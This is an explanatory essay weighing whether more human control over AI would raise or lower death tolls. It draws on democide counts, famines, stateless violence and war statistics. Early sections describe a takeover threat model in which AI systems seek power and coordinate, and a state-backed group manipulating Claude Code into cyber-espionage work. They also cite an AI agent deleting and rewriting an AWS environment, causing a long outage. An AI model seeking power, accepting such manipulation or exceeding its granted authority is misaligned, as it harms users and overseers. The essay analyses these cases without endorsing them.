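# Would more human control over AI reduce or increase death and suffering?

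## What does "more human control over AI" mean, and what is it compared with?

Human control over artificial intelligence (AI) is the ability of some people to decide what an AI system does, correct it and stop it. Researchers, governments and AI companies propose more of it mainly as a safety measure. They argue that it would reduce deaths, because an AI system that nobody can stop might kill people in pursuit of its own goal, and a system that anybody may use for anything might help a terrorist kill people.

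People in charge have caused many of the worst death tolls on record. Hitler, Stalin and Mao controlled their states, officials and soldiers carried out their orders, and millions of unarmed people died. The political scientist R. J. Rummel used the word democide for the killing of unarmed people by governments, in and out of war. A technology that carries out orders reliably could make democide easier, so more human control over AI might reduce or increase deaths, depending on who would hold the control and what would happen without it.

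### Who decides, and how many share the control

People who call for "more human control" may be concerned with whether a person or an AI system makes the decision, or with whether few or many people share control. Someone who wants an officer to approve every drone strike, for example, is concerned with who makes the decision. Wanting the strongest AI models kept inside a few well-guarded companies is a view about how many people share control, and someone who holds it might be happy for those models to run unsupervised. The two questions together give four possible arrangements.

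Human control over AI may be centralised, meaning that one or a few governments, companies or people control powerful AI. Anthropic, an American company, decides how its model Claude works, and it updated the model in February 2026. Stella Laurenzo, the AI director of the chip maker AMD, then complained publicly that her team was putting in the same effort while the model needed 80 times as many requests to produce worse work. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) uses the episode to show how a firm can overestimate its tools. The episode is also a small example of centralised control, because AMD could protest or change supplier, but Anthropic decided what the model did.

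Many people may control AI. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model this way in January 2025 and cannot recall the copies. Each owner controls a separate copy, unlike voters, who jointly control one system through a parliament. A parliament can refuse a dangerous request, but if a million people each have a copy, only one of them has to be willing to carry it out. This danger is called dispersed misuse, which means serious harm done with AI by one of the many people or groups that have access to it. Customers of closed models can also cause such harm. Chin and colleagues cite a group, allegedly backed by a state, that manipulated Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code into doing much of the work of a cyber-espionage campaign.

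AI can make decisions within limits that people set. A self-driving car senses the road, chooses what to do and steers without a person's help, but people still pick the destination, write the traffic laws and have the power to take the car off the road. These limits do not guarantee safety. In 2018, an automated Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. Its software detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but did not correctly classify her as a pedestrian or predict her path.

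More human control can also be compared with letting AI decide without limits. In December 2025 Kiro, an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks by itself), deleted and rewrote a whole software environment at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, and an outage of more than 13 hours followed. Somebody had inadvertently given the agent the authority to do this. It is only a small example, because people got the service back.

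"Unconstrained AI" can mean AI that no one can reliably direct or stop, or AI that anyone may use without limits. The distinction matters for counting deaths because the harm comes from the system's own goals or errors in the first case and from its users in the second, and a remedy for one may do nothing about the other.

Real arrangements fall between these four. Major General William Taylor of the US Army has said that he consults ChatGPT for leadership decisions, which affect thousands of soldiers. He still gives the orders, but an outsider would have trouble telling how much he decides himself. In a handover, which goes further, people deliberately transfer high-level decisions to AI systems. Albania appointed a chatbot named Diella as a government minister in 2025, which was a handover at least formally.

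### Alignment, takeover and power grabs

Alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues the goals that a particular person or group intends it to pursue. That person or group is the alignment target. People often use "aligned" to mean "safe" or "good", which causes much confusion, because a system perfectly aligned with a dictator could still harm his subjects.

The two large dangers differ in who ends up with the power. In an AI takeover, AI systems gain power over humanity against people's will. In a power grab, a person or small group uses AI to seize or entrench power over everyone else. The philosopher Adam Bales separates them at the start of *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024) and adds that people could also lose power because AI might make the world too complicated for anyone to understand well enough to steer.

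Many takeover scenarios involve superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Bales describes a scenario that assumes somewhat less, in which AI systems outperform people in many fields, outnumber them, and already run parts of armies and economies. Some of them choose their actions to promote a goal. Money, technology and political influence help with almost any goal, so these systems try to get more of all three, and may succeed if they can coordinate. Bales thinks this possibility is worth studying but doubts that AI will seek power insatiably, partly because he expects people to take precautions.

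A power grab with AI usually needs AI that obeys. A general planning a coup without AI needs soldiers to occupy the parliament, police to arrest its members and clerks to run the state afterwards, and any of them might refuse. AI systems could replace these people only if the systems did what he wanted, including things most people would call crimes. A poorly aligned system might ignore the order or arrest the wrong people. It might also use the general's access to the barracks for some purpose of its own, turning the coup into an AI takeover in which he loses power too.

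The obedience does not have to be complete. Chin and colleagues illustrate this with a delivery company and its truck drivers. The company's goals and a driver's goals have to agree only where they affect each other, and the company has no reason to care whether the driver learns the guitar after work. Likewise, the general needs obedience only for the tasks of the coup and for holding on to power. Some plotters might not need obedience at all. A plotter might profit from the chaos that an uncontrolled system causes, or an AI system with its own aims might help him for as long as that served those aims. Whether better alignment therefore raises the danger of misuse is a separate dispute.

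### Control for whom?

Chin and colleagues complain that people write at length about losing control of AI without first defining control. They define it, without mentioning AI, as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals that would not come about anyway, and to reliably achieve them. Whoever has control must be able to choose goals and change them, and must have a working loop of sensing, deciding and acting, as in a thermostat. The system also needs enough capacity for the conditions it faces (a heater that copes with a mild winter may fail in a blizzard), and the goals of its parts must fit the goals of the whole.

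This kind of control is broader than control over an AI system. People may be able to switch off every AI system they own and still fail to get food, peace or a fair trial. Chin and colleagues mention that AI-generated fake evidence could overwhelm courts. Judges would then lose some of their control, even though no AI system had gained it.

The definition also doesn't require the goals to be decent. A tyrant who reliably gets what he wants is in control, which largely explains how human control can coexist with high death tolls.

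The same event can therefore be control for one party and loss of control for another. Chin and colleagues imagine a truck driver who steals his load and drives it across a state line, so that he is in control but his company no longer is. Similarly, when someone successfully seizes power over a country, the new ruler commands the AI and everyone else loses the ability to set their own goals or reach them. Chin and colleagues therefore insist on asking who is in control and at what level.

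Saying that "humanity" keeps control hides which humans have it. Bales defines disenfranchisement as humans no longer having influence over the course of civilisation. A world that follows the whims of a single human dictator does not meet this definition, since a human still decides. Humanity as a species would have kept control even though nearly every human had lost it. Bales acknowledges the problem in a note, which says that a cruel dictator losing control of a society is different from a democracy losing it.

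Everyone can also lose control at once. Two booksellers on Amazon once used software that set the price of a book automatically, and the two programs reacted to each other until the price passed 23 million dollars. Neither the sellers nor Amazon wanted that. Chin and colleagues' paper describes a more dangerous, hypothetical case. An AI system that watches a border starts to make too many errors, so the government sends troops to compensate. The neighbouring state mistakes this for an attack and responds in kind. Both governments wanted security but end up at war.

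### Which danger comes first?

Some disputes about AI risk are about whether to fear people or machines first. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) examined what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI between April 2018 and March 2026. They had language models break each guest's argument into premises and mark where opposing arguments diverge. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and accepted 196 without reservation.

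Koçak and colleagues sorted the arguments about existential risk, the danger that AI wipes out humanity or does comparable damage, under a handful of questions, including "Is the risk human misuse — or autonomous AI agency?" Eight speakers argued that AI is a tool without a will, so the danger lies in the people who direct it. The researchers count them as optimists because they doubt that AI will turn on humanity by itself. Seven others feared that a few states or companies would use powerful AI to subjugate whole populations, perhaps permanently, and three feared malevolent individuals. These ten arguments count as pessimistic. People on both sides therefore worry about how humans will use AI. According to Koçak and colleagues, they disagree about whether misuse replaces the danger from autonomous AI or adds to it. Another five speakers wanted climate change, nuclear weapons, engineered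 pathogens and AI-enabled conflict dealt with before the risk of an AI takeover.

Two separate interviews, which the researchers matched, show how the question of whether few or many actors control AI gets mixed up with the question of takeover. The AI researcher Yann LeCun expects breakthroughs to spread so quickly that no single actor keeps a decisive lead, and he expects well-behaved AI systems to help defeat rogue ones. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues, in effect, that this helps only if the world survives the first failure. Both regard human extinction as unacceptable.

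That pattern held for the existential-risk debate in general. When Koçak and colleagues traced opposing arguments back to their starting points, about 40 per cent of the differences were over what causes what, 26 per cent were over forecasts and only 11 per cent were over values. These figures give some reason to think that evidence could shift the disagreement over misuse. They cannot show how much of that disagreement is factual, because they describe the whole existential-risk debate and come from podcast guests, who are not a representative sample of experts. However, across all the topics in the study, speakers left over 40 per cent of their value premises unstated, a larger share than for any other kind of premise.

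### What a comparison has to state

A policy can reduce deaths while adding to suffering, or the reverse. Bales's other two forms of disempowerment illustrate the difference. Incapacitation is the loss of the power to build a decent life, including the power to get food and shelter, and it can kill directly. Domination, where someone holds illegitimate power over others, may kill few people but make a great many miserable for decades. Disenfranchisement might even leave daily life comfortable. At the extremes, a sudden and painless extinction would cause some eight billion deaths and little suffering, while a stable tyranny could cause widespread suffering but few deaths beyond those from old age and illness.

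Whether human control saves lives depends on the alternative, so the alternative needs to be stated. Suppose a government proposes to restrict the strongest AI models to three companies. Compared with releasing the models to everyone, this might prevent a terrorist attack. It seems less beneficial compared with a treaty under which nobody builds them, or with the same three companies under a court that can overrule them. Each alternative also has several possible outcomes, and the usual way to combine them is to calculate expected loss, which is the sum of each bad outcome's probability multiplied by its harm.

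The answer also depends on the time span. As an invented example, suppose centralised control prevents a disaster that would have killed a million people but produces a tyranny that kills 10,000 people a year. The total death toll is lower with centralised control for the first hundred years and higher after that. People could hope that past tyrannies would end within a century. The worry with AI is lock-in, a state of affairs, such as a tyranny, that can no longer be reversed.

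Last, the claim must specify whose lives count. A government may count its own citizens and leave out the people its weapons kill abroad. Some people would count future generations, which makes extinction far worse than any disaster with survivors. A few do not insist on human survival at all. Four of the podcast speakers took comfort in the thought that machines could carry life from Earth and the human legacy into space even if biological humans died. The study classifies that argument as optimistic.

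## Have more people died from concentrated power or from its absence?

As far as anyone has counted, concentrated power has killed more people than its absence. Governments killed tens of millions of unarmed people in the twentieth century, most of them under rulers whom nobody could overrule. Places without a working government have had fewer violent deaths in total, but most of those places were small. By some estimates, people in societies without a state were more likely to die violently than Germans or Russians were in the twentieth century, including both world wars.

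Researchers therefore look at death rates, usually given per 100,000 people per year, as well as total deaths. A village of 200 that loses one person to violence every year has a rate of 500, and a country of 100 million would need half a million violent deaths a year to match it. Both measures matter for AI, because if a government controlled the whole world, its rate of killing would apply to about eight billion people.

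### Counting the victims of governments

*Death By Government* (Rummel, 1994) gives the best-known count of democide. Rummel collected more than 8,100 estimates from over a thousand sources, covering 219 regimes and groups. For each one, he worked out the lowest and highest toll he thought possible, then picked a figure in between that he considered conservative. His total was almost 170 million people shot, starved, bombed, worked to death or otherwise killed by governments from 1900 to 1987. He thought the true number could be near 360 million. He put battle deaths in all international and civil wars over the same period at about 38.5 million.

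The world's population averaged a little under three billion over those years, so the 170 million deaths from democide work out to roughly 70 per 100,000 people a year, and the battle deaths to about 16.

Rummel's ratio depends on which deaths are counted as battle deaths and which as democide. People often quote 40 to 60 million deaths for the Second World War. Rummel counted only 15 million of these as battle deaths and most of the others as democide, including around 20 million civilians and prisoners killed by the Nazis. He also counted deaths from the British food blockade of Germany in the First World War and the Allied bombing of German and Japanese cities as democide. Anyone who regards blockades and bombing as warfare would count those as battle deaths instead.

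Rummel later revised his total upwards. On his web page *20th Century Democide*, he started from 174 million deaths for the whole century and added 38 million for the Chinese famine of 1958 to 1962, which he had previously counted as zero. He added another 50 million for the European colonies, where his earlier figure was 870,000. Rummel (2005) told readers in an email that a study of King Leopold's rule in the Congo had prompted the colonial revision. These two decisions about what to include raised his total by half, to 262 million.

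Other scholars mostly arrive at lower numbers, particularly for communist governments, according to Akarinohon's encyclopaedia entry *Rummel's Law*. The political scientists Barbara Harff and Ted Robert Gurr counted no more than 16 million deaths from genocide and political mass murder between the Second World War and the late 1980s. Rummel replied that the Chinese Communist Party alone had killed some 35 million. Part of this gap exists because democide covers more kinds of killing than Harff and Gurr counted, but his Soviet figures have a more serious problem. He believed the Soviet labour camps had probably killed almost 40 million people. The Soviet archives, which historians could study after 1991, record fewer than two million deaths in the camps and penal colonies under Stalin. The records are incomplete, but few historians think the missing deaths come close to making up the difference.

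Rummel's method helps to explain such errors. If one author repeats a wild rumour and another gives a careful estimate, a figure between the two is still partly based on the rumour. Collecting thousands of estimates doesn't fix this when many copy each other. But even if he overstated democide by a factor of two, the corrected total would still be more than twice his estimate of battle deaths.

### Does power itself kill?

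Rummel drew a law from his data: "Power kills, absolute Power kills absolutely." He attributed almost 138 million deaths to totalitarian governments. By his count, democide (murder by government) by democracies caused only about one per cent of all deaths from democide and battle. He argued that when one group commands everything, nobody can stop it from acting. In a free society, he thought, churches, unions, newspapers, parties and government offices have conflicting interests, so a leader who wants to kill a minority has to bring many of them along, and somebody is likely to leak the plan.

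The pattern in the totals is strong, but it comes largely from a few governments. Rummel attributed about 62 million deaths to the Soviet Union, 35 million to communist China and 21 million to Nazi Germany, together around 70 per cent of his original total. Hundreds of other autocrats ruled during the century without killing on that scale. Unchecked power may allow mass killing, but something else must explain why only some rulers choose it.

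In *Final Solutions* (2004), the political scientist Benjamin Valentino argued that mass killing usually begins as a plan by a small group of leaders, who adopt it when they think nothing else will achieve their aims or remove a threat. Communist leaders wanted to remake farming against the farmers' will. Other leaders wanted to remove an ethnic group from a territory, or faced guerrillas whom their armies could not find among the villagers. In his account, ordinary people's hatreds matter less than most observers assume. Leaders need some willing killers and a passive population, though AI might change that requirement.

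In *No Lessons Learned from the Holocaust?* (2003), Harff statistically compared 126 civil wars and regime collapses that began between 1955 and 1997 to find what distinguished the 35 that led to genocide or political mass murder. The risk was higher where the government was autocratic, where the rulers held an ideology that excluded part of the population, and where genocide had happened before. Her model combined these with three other factors (the scale of the upheaval, a ruling elite from an ethnic minority, and little foreign trade) and classified about three quarters of the cases correctly.

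Harff studied only countries already in crisis, so her study cannot show how dangerous an autocracy is outside a crisis. It does make the distinction between too much power and too little less clear, because many of the killers commanded an army and a police force yet were losing control of the country. A ruler seems most dangerous to his subjects when he is frightened and still has the means to kill, since he may have no reason to kill if he feels safe and may be unable to once he has lost control entirely.

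### How false reports became a famine

The largest single disaster under one government in the twentieth century began with the Great Leap Forward, an economic campaign Mao Zedong launched in 1958 to overtake British industry and reach communism before the Soviet Union did. About 30 million people starved, or roughly one in twenty Chinese, according to the Association for Asian Studies' *China's Great Leap Forward*. Over three years, that is about 1,700 deaths per 100,000 people a year.

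*The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015) gives a range of 16.5 to 45 million deaths. The historian Frank Dikötter, who worked in provincial and local party archives, estimates that at least 45 million people died, at least 2.5 million of them from beatings or torture. Researchers reached most of these figures by comparing the number of deaths in the famine years with the normal number, and they disagree about both numbers.

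China produced almost three times as much food in 1959 as its population needed to subsist, according to an earlier version of the study, *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-61*. Yet more people died in the regions that produced more food per head. The researchers found this pattern only in the famine years. Normally, regions with more food have fewer deaths.

Meng and colleagues attribute this to how the government collected grain. It set the amounts in advance based on the harvest it expected, took a larger share from productive regions, and could not adjust when the harvest fell short. Suppose, as an invented example, that one village expects 500 kilograms of grain per person and another of the same size expects 240. The state orders 270 kilograms per person from the first and 10 from the second, so that each keeps 230. Both harvests then fall short by a tenth. The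 first village harvests 450 kilograms per person, still delivers 270 and keeps 180. The second harvests 216, delivers 10 and keeps 206. If a person needs 190 kilograms to survive, people starve in the more productive village, although the two villages together have kept enough for everyone.

*Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations* (Fan, Xiong and Zhou, 2016) found that local officials competed to exaggerate their yields instead of reporting the shortfall, because they wanted to please Mao. A county that had claimed a record harvest could not then argue against a record grain quota. The inflated numbers also hid the hunger from the central government, which organised no systematic relief until two years after the famine started.

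This account attributes the famine mainly to a failure of information. Zhou (2016) partly disagrees in *Re-examining the History of the Great Famine in China through Documentary Evidence*. Her documents from Chinese state archives indicate that the failure of the Great Leap was evident early and that officials deliberately ignored it. The two views are more compatible than they seem. In the summer of 1959 the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the campaign in a letter to Mao. Mao dismissed him and began a purge of "right opportunists", after which any official who reported hunger risked being called one.

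The famine belongs in a count of democide only if it was a crime rather than an error, which is why Rummel's entry for it could jump from zero to 38 million. The distinction also affects the remedy. Better statistics might have prevented an honest mistake, but once Mao knew and continued anyway, only someone able to overrule him could have stopped it.

The economist Amartya Sen generalized this point in *Development as Freedom* (1999), writing that no famine had ever occurred in a working democracy. A government that faces elections and a free press hears about hunger early and will lose office if it does nothing. The Bengal famine of 1943 happened under British rule, and India has had no famine on that scale since independence, despite bad harvests and great poverty.

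Sen did not think democracy had therefore saved more Indian lives overall. In *Hunger and Public Action* (1989), he and Jean Drèze calculated that nearly four million more people died in India each year in the mid-1980s than would have died at China's ordinary death rate. Every eight years or so, these extra deaths from poverty and disease equaled the number of deaths in China's famine. Newspapers and voters respond to a famine but put up with malnutrition. China's rulers built rural clinics and extended schooling with the same unchecked power that had caused the famine. Any comparison that counts only massacres and famines omits this benefit of concentrated power.

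### Violence where no state exists

The case that more people die without concentrated power starts with societies that never had a state. The archaeologist Lawrence Keeley argued in *War Before Civilization* (1996) that other archaeologists had understated how violent the past was, and that raids and ambushes among small societies killed a larger share of people than modern wars do. The economist Samuel Bowles (2009) used evidence from ancient burials and from anthropologists' observations of hunter-gatherers to estimate that warfare caused about 14 per cent of deaths in such groups. In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), the psychologist Steven Pinker compiled figures for 27 stateless societies and found an average of 524 war deaths per 100,000 people a year, several times the rate for Germany in the twentieth century.

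These averages rest on a doubtful sample. Anthropologists often chose to study groups with a reputation for fighting, and by the time they arrived, many of the groups had already encountered guns, new diseases and settlers who wanted their land. Archaeologists are more likely to publish a mass grave than an ordinary cemetery. Rates also vary widely between societies. Richard Lee counted 22 killings in about fifty years among the !Kung of southern Africa, or roughly 29 per 100,000 people a year.

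The anthropologists Douglas Fry and Patrik Söderberg (2013) examined 21 societies of mobile foragers, whose way of life most resembles that of early humans. They found 148 killings. Lone killers committed more than half of them, many grew out of personal quarrels, and almost half occurred in one society, the Tiwi of northern Australia. Fry and Söderberg concluded that most of the killings were not acts of war.

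That is a good reply to the claim that early humans waged constant war. It is a weaker reply to the claim that life without a state was dangerous, because quarrels between neighbours also killed people, and a court or a police force might have prevented those deaths as well as deaths in raids. Fry and Söderberg classified killings by type and did not try to estimate the death rate.

The criminologist Manuel Eisner (2003) collected estimates of European homicide rates from coroners' rolls, court files and later national statistics. In much of Europe, the rate fell from roughly 20–40 per 100,000 people a year in the late Middle Ages to about one by the middle of the twentieth century. Over the same centuries, kings and cities replaced private revenge with courts, which suggests that central power saved lives. Eisner doubts that this is the full explanation, since some Italian cities with elaborate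 courts and policing remained violent long after northern Europe had become safer.

Homicide figures also leave out most killing by states. A European state that cut homicide from 30 to 1 per 100,000 saved 29 lives per 100,000 people a year, while Rummel's worldwide figures for democide and battle come to about 86 deaths per 100,000 a year. The twentieth-century state therefore appears to have caused more deaths than it prevented if the baseline is late medieval Europe, but to have prevented far more than it caused if the baseline is Pinker's stateless societies. Much of the argument over which extreme is deadlier depends on which baseline is right, and the evidence for Pinker's is much weaker.

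### Somalia before and after its state

Somalia allows a comparison that doesn't depend on guesses about prehistory. Mohamed Siad Barre ruled the country as a dictator until January 1991. In the late 1980s his forces bombed the northern city of Hargeisa and killed tens of thousands of people, most of them from the Isaaq clan. After he fled, no group managed to replace him, and militias fought over the capital and looted food. Estimates of the deaths from famine and fighting in 1991 and 1992 are commonly 200,000 or more. The collapse therefore seems to have killed more people in two years than Barre did in his worst two years.

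The economist Peter Leeson argued in *Better Off Stateless* (2007) that most Somalis had gained from losing their government. He compared the last five years of Siad Barre's rule with 2000 to 2005 and found improvement on 14 of 18 measures, including life expectancy and infant mortality. The comparison leaves out the civil war and famine of the early 1990s. Some of the improvement may also have come from foreign aid, money sent home by emigrants and cheaper medicine rather than from statelessness. Still, the comparison shows that losing a predatory government can be less harmful than people expect once the fighting dies down.

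Somalia has since regained an internationally recognised government, though a weak one. In 2011 another famine killed about a quarter of a million people, many of them in areas where the Islamist group al-Shabaab kept aid agencies out. The conflict monitor ACLED counted more than 9,090 deaths from political violence in Somalia in 2025 and over 4,500 in Haiti, where gangs control most of the capital, according to the journalist Reimann's article *Zivilisten zum Abschuss freigegeben*. Somalia has around 19 million people and Haiti 12 million, so the rates are about 48 and 38 deaths per 100,000.

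### Why a quiet century proves little

Averages are a poor guide here because a few events account for most of the deaths. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) reports a median of 7,900 battle deaths for wars between states since 1823. The Second World War had more than 16.6 million, over 2,000 times as many.

The sizes of the larger wars follow a power law, in which the probability of a war with $x$ deaths is proportional to $x^{-\alpha}$. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) estimated $\alpha$ at 1.53. At that value, wars that kill between one and ten million people are about 30 per cent as common as wars that kill between 100,000 and one million, but they kill ten times as many people on average. Over a long enough period, the larger wars would therefore kill about three times as many people in total. If nothing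 limited the size of a war, the average number of deaths per war would be infinite.

A conflict can't kill more people than are alive. Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, included that limit when they estimated the average toll of a conflict. They used 565 conflicts since the year 1 that had more than 3,000 casualties, including some of the mass killing under Stalin and Mao. They estimated that the true average is at least one and a half times the recorded average, because the record is too short to include the worst conflicts that could happen.

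Violence without a state consists of many small events, so a few decades of observation are enough to estimate its rate fairly well. Deaths from concentrated power come mostly from a few enormous events that may be generations apart. A researcher who stopped counting in 1910 would have missed the deaths under Stalin, Hitler and Mao, and could easily have concluded that central government was the safe choice. For the same reason, several quiet decades under an unchecked ruler are weak evidence about the risk he poses.

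It also complicates Pinker's claim that violence has declined, which relies heavily on the absence of a war between great powers since 1945. Clauset tested whether this "long peace" could be luck. He kept the starting dates of 95 wars between 1823 and 2003, gave each war a size drawn at random from the historical sizes, and repeated this many times. Only five large wars (each with at least 26,625 battle deaths) actually began from 1940 to 2003. The simulations assumed that the underlying danger never changed, yet 62 per cent of them produced a stretch at least that peaceful. Clauset estimates that the peace would have to last about another century to be convincing statistical evidence that the danger had fallen. If the danger has not changed, the chance of a war as deadly as the Second World War within a hundred years is 43 per cent.

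Cirillo and Taleb reached a similar view by studying the time between conflicts. In their data, conflicts with at least five million casualties occur 93 years apart on average, and the gaps vary enormously, so seventy years without one is unremarkable. The political scientist Bear Braumoeller argued in *Only the Dead* (2019) that wars have not become less likely to escalate, although he found that states began fewer conflicts after the Cold War ended.

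Other tests favour Pinker. *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths* (Fagan, Knight and colleagues, 2019) used an algorithm to find dates when the pattern of deaths shifted, without giving it any candidate dates. It found shifts around 1910 and 1950, on either side of the world wars, and others in the 1830s and in 1994. *Pi-Change* (2026) also found support for a decline over the last eighty years, but it is weaker evidence because its algorithm was given 1914 and 1939 as likely turning points.

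Clauset's result is also weaker than it may sound. His test needs another hundred years of data to detect the peace, so it would miss many real improvements, and he accepts that a moderate change may have happened. He also points out that population has grown so fast that dividing deaths by population nearly always produces a decline. That division is still right for measuring a person's risk of dying in war, but it does not show that governments have become less inclined to fight.

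### Who is killing now

Recent death tolls from organised violence are high for recent decades but low compared with those of the world wars. *UCDP* (2026), the yearly release from Uppsala University's conflict data programme, counts around 244,600 deaths in 2025, or about three per 100,000 people worldwide. PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, ranks 2025 as the third deadliest year since 1989 and gives 188,000 deaths for 2024. Uppsala recorded 65 conflicts involving at least one state, the most since its records began in 1946. Lebanon24, a Lebanese news site, reports that Uppsala's preliminary figures for January to April 2026 were nearly double those for the same months of 2025.

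Early death counts tend to change. *Organized violence 1989–2022* (Davies, Pettersson and Öberg, 2023) gave 237,000 deaths for 2022. A year later, *Organized violence 1989–2023* (Davies, Engström and colleagues, 2024) raised the 2022 figure to 310,000. Monitors can also disagree about the same place. ACLED attributed 17,000 deaths to all the fighting in Sudan in the year to November 2025. Uppsala puts civilian deaths there above 60,000, most of them in massacres after a paramilitary force took the city of El Fasher.

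Our World in Data's *Millions have died in conflicts since the Cold War* (2024) uses Uppsala's figures to count 4.2 million deaths from 1989 to 2025. About 800,000 of them, almost a fifth, occurred in Rwanda, nearly all in the 1994 genocide. Wars between governments and rebels caused half of the deaths, while fighting in which no state took part, such as wars between drug cartels, caused about a tenth. The totals exclude deaths from starvation and disease, which often outnumber those from weapons.

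The rest can't all be blamed on governments. In a civil war, a government may crush its opponents or fail to protect anyone, and often it does both. The massacre in El Fasher, for example, is hard to classify. It looks like a product of state collapse because the killers did not belong to Sudan's army, but they had total power over the people they had captured.

The size of wars gives a better clue to what strong states add to the death toll. Clauset and colleagues take their counts from the Correlates of War, a widely used data set that lists 38 wars between states since 1946, with an average of about 93,000 battle deaths, and 191 civil wars, with an average of about 21,000. That makes roughly 3.5 million battle deaths in wars between states and 4 million in civil wars. Civil wars have killed slightly more combatants overall because they are so much more common. However, wars between states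 carry a continuing risk of escalation, while very large civil wars tend to lose intensity because a rebel army runs short of men and money long before a government does.

The table puts the main figures on one scale. Pinker and Eisner report rates, and the other figures are rough estimates made by dividing deaths by population.

| Case | Cause of death | Deaths per 100,000 people a year |
|---|---|---|
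| Cambodia under the Khmer Rouge, 1975–78 (Rummel) | democide | about 8,000 |
| China, Great Leap Forward (Association for Asian Studies) | famine | about 1,700 |
| Average of 27 stateless societies (Pinker) | war | 524 |
| World, 1900–87 (Rummel) | democide | about 70 |
| Somalia, 2025 (ACLED) | political violence | about 48 |
| Late medieval Europe (Eisner) | homicide | 20 to 40 |
| World, 2025 (Uppsala University) | organised violence | about 3 |

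Rummel estimates that the Khmer Rouge killed over 31 per cent of Cambodia's population in less than four years. That is an annual rate about 15 times the average for the stateless societies, even using Pinker's high figure for them. The worst cases of concentrated power have therefore killed at a higher rate than is typical of stateless societies, as well as killing more people in total. Life under a typical government, though, is far safer than either.

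### Are constrained states the safest?

In *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that liberty needs a state strong enough to enforce laws and a society strong enough to restrain the state. If the state is too weak, people live in fear of feuds and warlords, or under customs so strict that they leave little freedom. If society is too weak, the state becomes despotic. In their view, countries stay safe only while state and society keep pace with each other.

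Sen's point about famine, Rummel's low figures for democracies and Harff's findings on autocracy all fit this view, but they don't prove that constraints on power make countries safer. Peace may partly produce the constraints, since rich, peaceful countries may find it easier to hold elections and tolerate opposition, while countries under threat tend to give their leaders emergency powers. Wealth might also produce both peace and constraints.

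Partial constraints on power may even be worse than none. Håvard Hegre and colleagues (2001) found that civil wars break out more often under governments between democracy and dictatorship than under either. Such governments let opponents organise but give them no reliable way to win. Later researchers questioned the result because the usual index of democracy lowers a country's score for political violence, so a lower score can be a result of civil war rather than a cause. Even so, the finding is a reason not to assume that loosening a dictatorship slightly will reduce the danger.

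Tables of deaths by type of government also understate the risk of democracy, because a democracy can become a dictatorship. Germany was a democracy when Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, and within two months its parliament had given his government the power to make laws without parliament's consent. The tables attribute every death that followed to dictatorship. A fair estimate of the risk under a constrained government would include the chance that the constraints fail, but nobody has a good figure for that.

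Colonial killing is an even harder problem for Rummel's law. His 1994 book already listed massacres by Americans in the Philippines, deaths in British concentration camps in South Africa and killings by the French in Algeria. He argued that these cases confirmed his law, because officials had carried them out in secret, behind censorship. That defence became much harder to maintain when he later added 50 million colonial deaths. If democracies were responsible for only half of them, their share of all democide would rise from around one per cent to about a tenth. That is still below the share of the world's people who lived in democracies in 1993, a quarter by his count, but democracies' advantage would be far smaller than he first claimed.

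A country can limit its ruler's power at home but not abroad. In Belgium, King Leopold II had to deal with a parliament, a constitution and newspapers. From 1885, he ruled the Congo as its personal owner, and his agents took hostages, burned villages and killed people to force others to collect rubber. The Congolese had no vote or court that could restrain him. Reports by missionaries and campaigners shamed the Belgian parliament into taking the colony from him in 1908. Similarly, during the Bengal famine of 1943, the elected government in London answered to British voters, and the people who starved could not remove it.

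## Would obedient AI remove what has held rulers back?

Even a ruler whom nobody can vote out needs other people to carry out orders. Stalin relied on officers, clerks and railwaymen to arrest people and take them to the camps, and if enough of them had stopped work, the arrests would have stopped. AI that reliably does what its owner wants could take over much of this work. How many deaths this would cause depends partly on how often people in such jobs have refused.

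### Why rulers need other people

The philosopher David Hume pointed out in 1741 that the governed always outnumber their governors, who can therefore rely only on opinion. Hume conceded that a sultan of Egypt might drive his subjects like animals, but he still had to win over his own guards. Dean Ball, who leads an OpenAI team that studies the concentration of power, adds in *These Parchment Barriers* that rulers depend on the officials who run the state and the workers whose taxes pay for it.

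Repression can require many people to keep cooperating. In 1989, East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, employed about 91,000 people full time, or roughly one for every 180 inhabitants, and also used well over 100,000 informers.

The need for people may also explain some of the good that governments do. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that states and economies have served human interests only because they needed people to take part. A government funded by taxes on its citizens' wages has a selfish reason to keep them healthy and teach them to read. If its taxes came from AI companies instead, it would lose that reason even if nobody seized power, and it could neglect its people as some oil-rich governments do.

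### Leipzig and Moscow

On 9 October 1989, a month before the Berlin Wall opened, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig against the East German government. About 8,000 police, soldiers and factory militiamen were waiting, and the city's hospitals had stocked up on blood. Four months earlier the Chinese army had shot protesters in Beijing, and East Germany's leaders had publicly approved. But some militiamen stayed at home, and three local party secretaries joined the conductor Kurt Masur in a public appeal for calm. Helmut Hackenberg, the district's acting party leader, phoned Berlin for instructions, got no clear answer and held his forces back.

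The men who tried to take over the Soviet Union on 19 August 1991 included the defence minister, the interior minister and the head of the KGB, the state security service. Formally, they commanded almost every armed person in the country. They confined President Gorbachev to his holiday house and sent thousands of soldiers and hundreds of tanks into Moscow. Crowds surrounded the Russian parliament, where Boris Yeltsin led the resistance, and a few tank crews joined him. Officers of the KGB's elite Alpha unit refused to storm the building. Three civilians died, and on the third day the defence minister ordered the troops out.

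In both cities the men giving the orders hesitated too, and obedient machines would not have removed their hesitation. Refusal also works only if enough people refuse. In Beijing in 1989, General Xu Qinxian would not lead his troops against the protesters, so his superiors replaced him and the army went in anyway.

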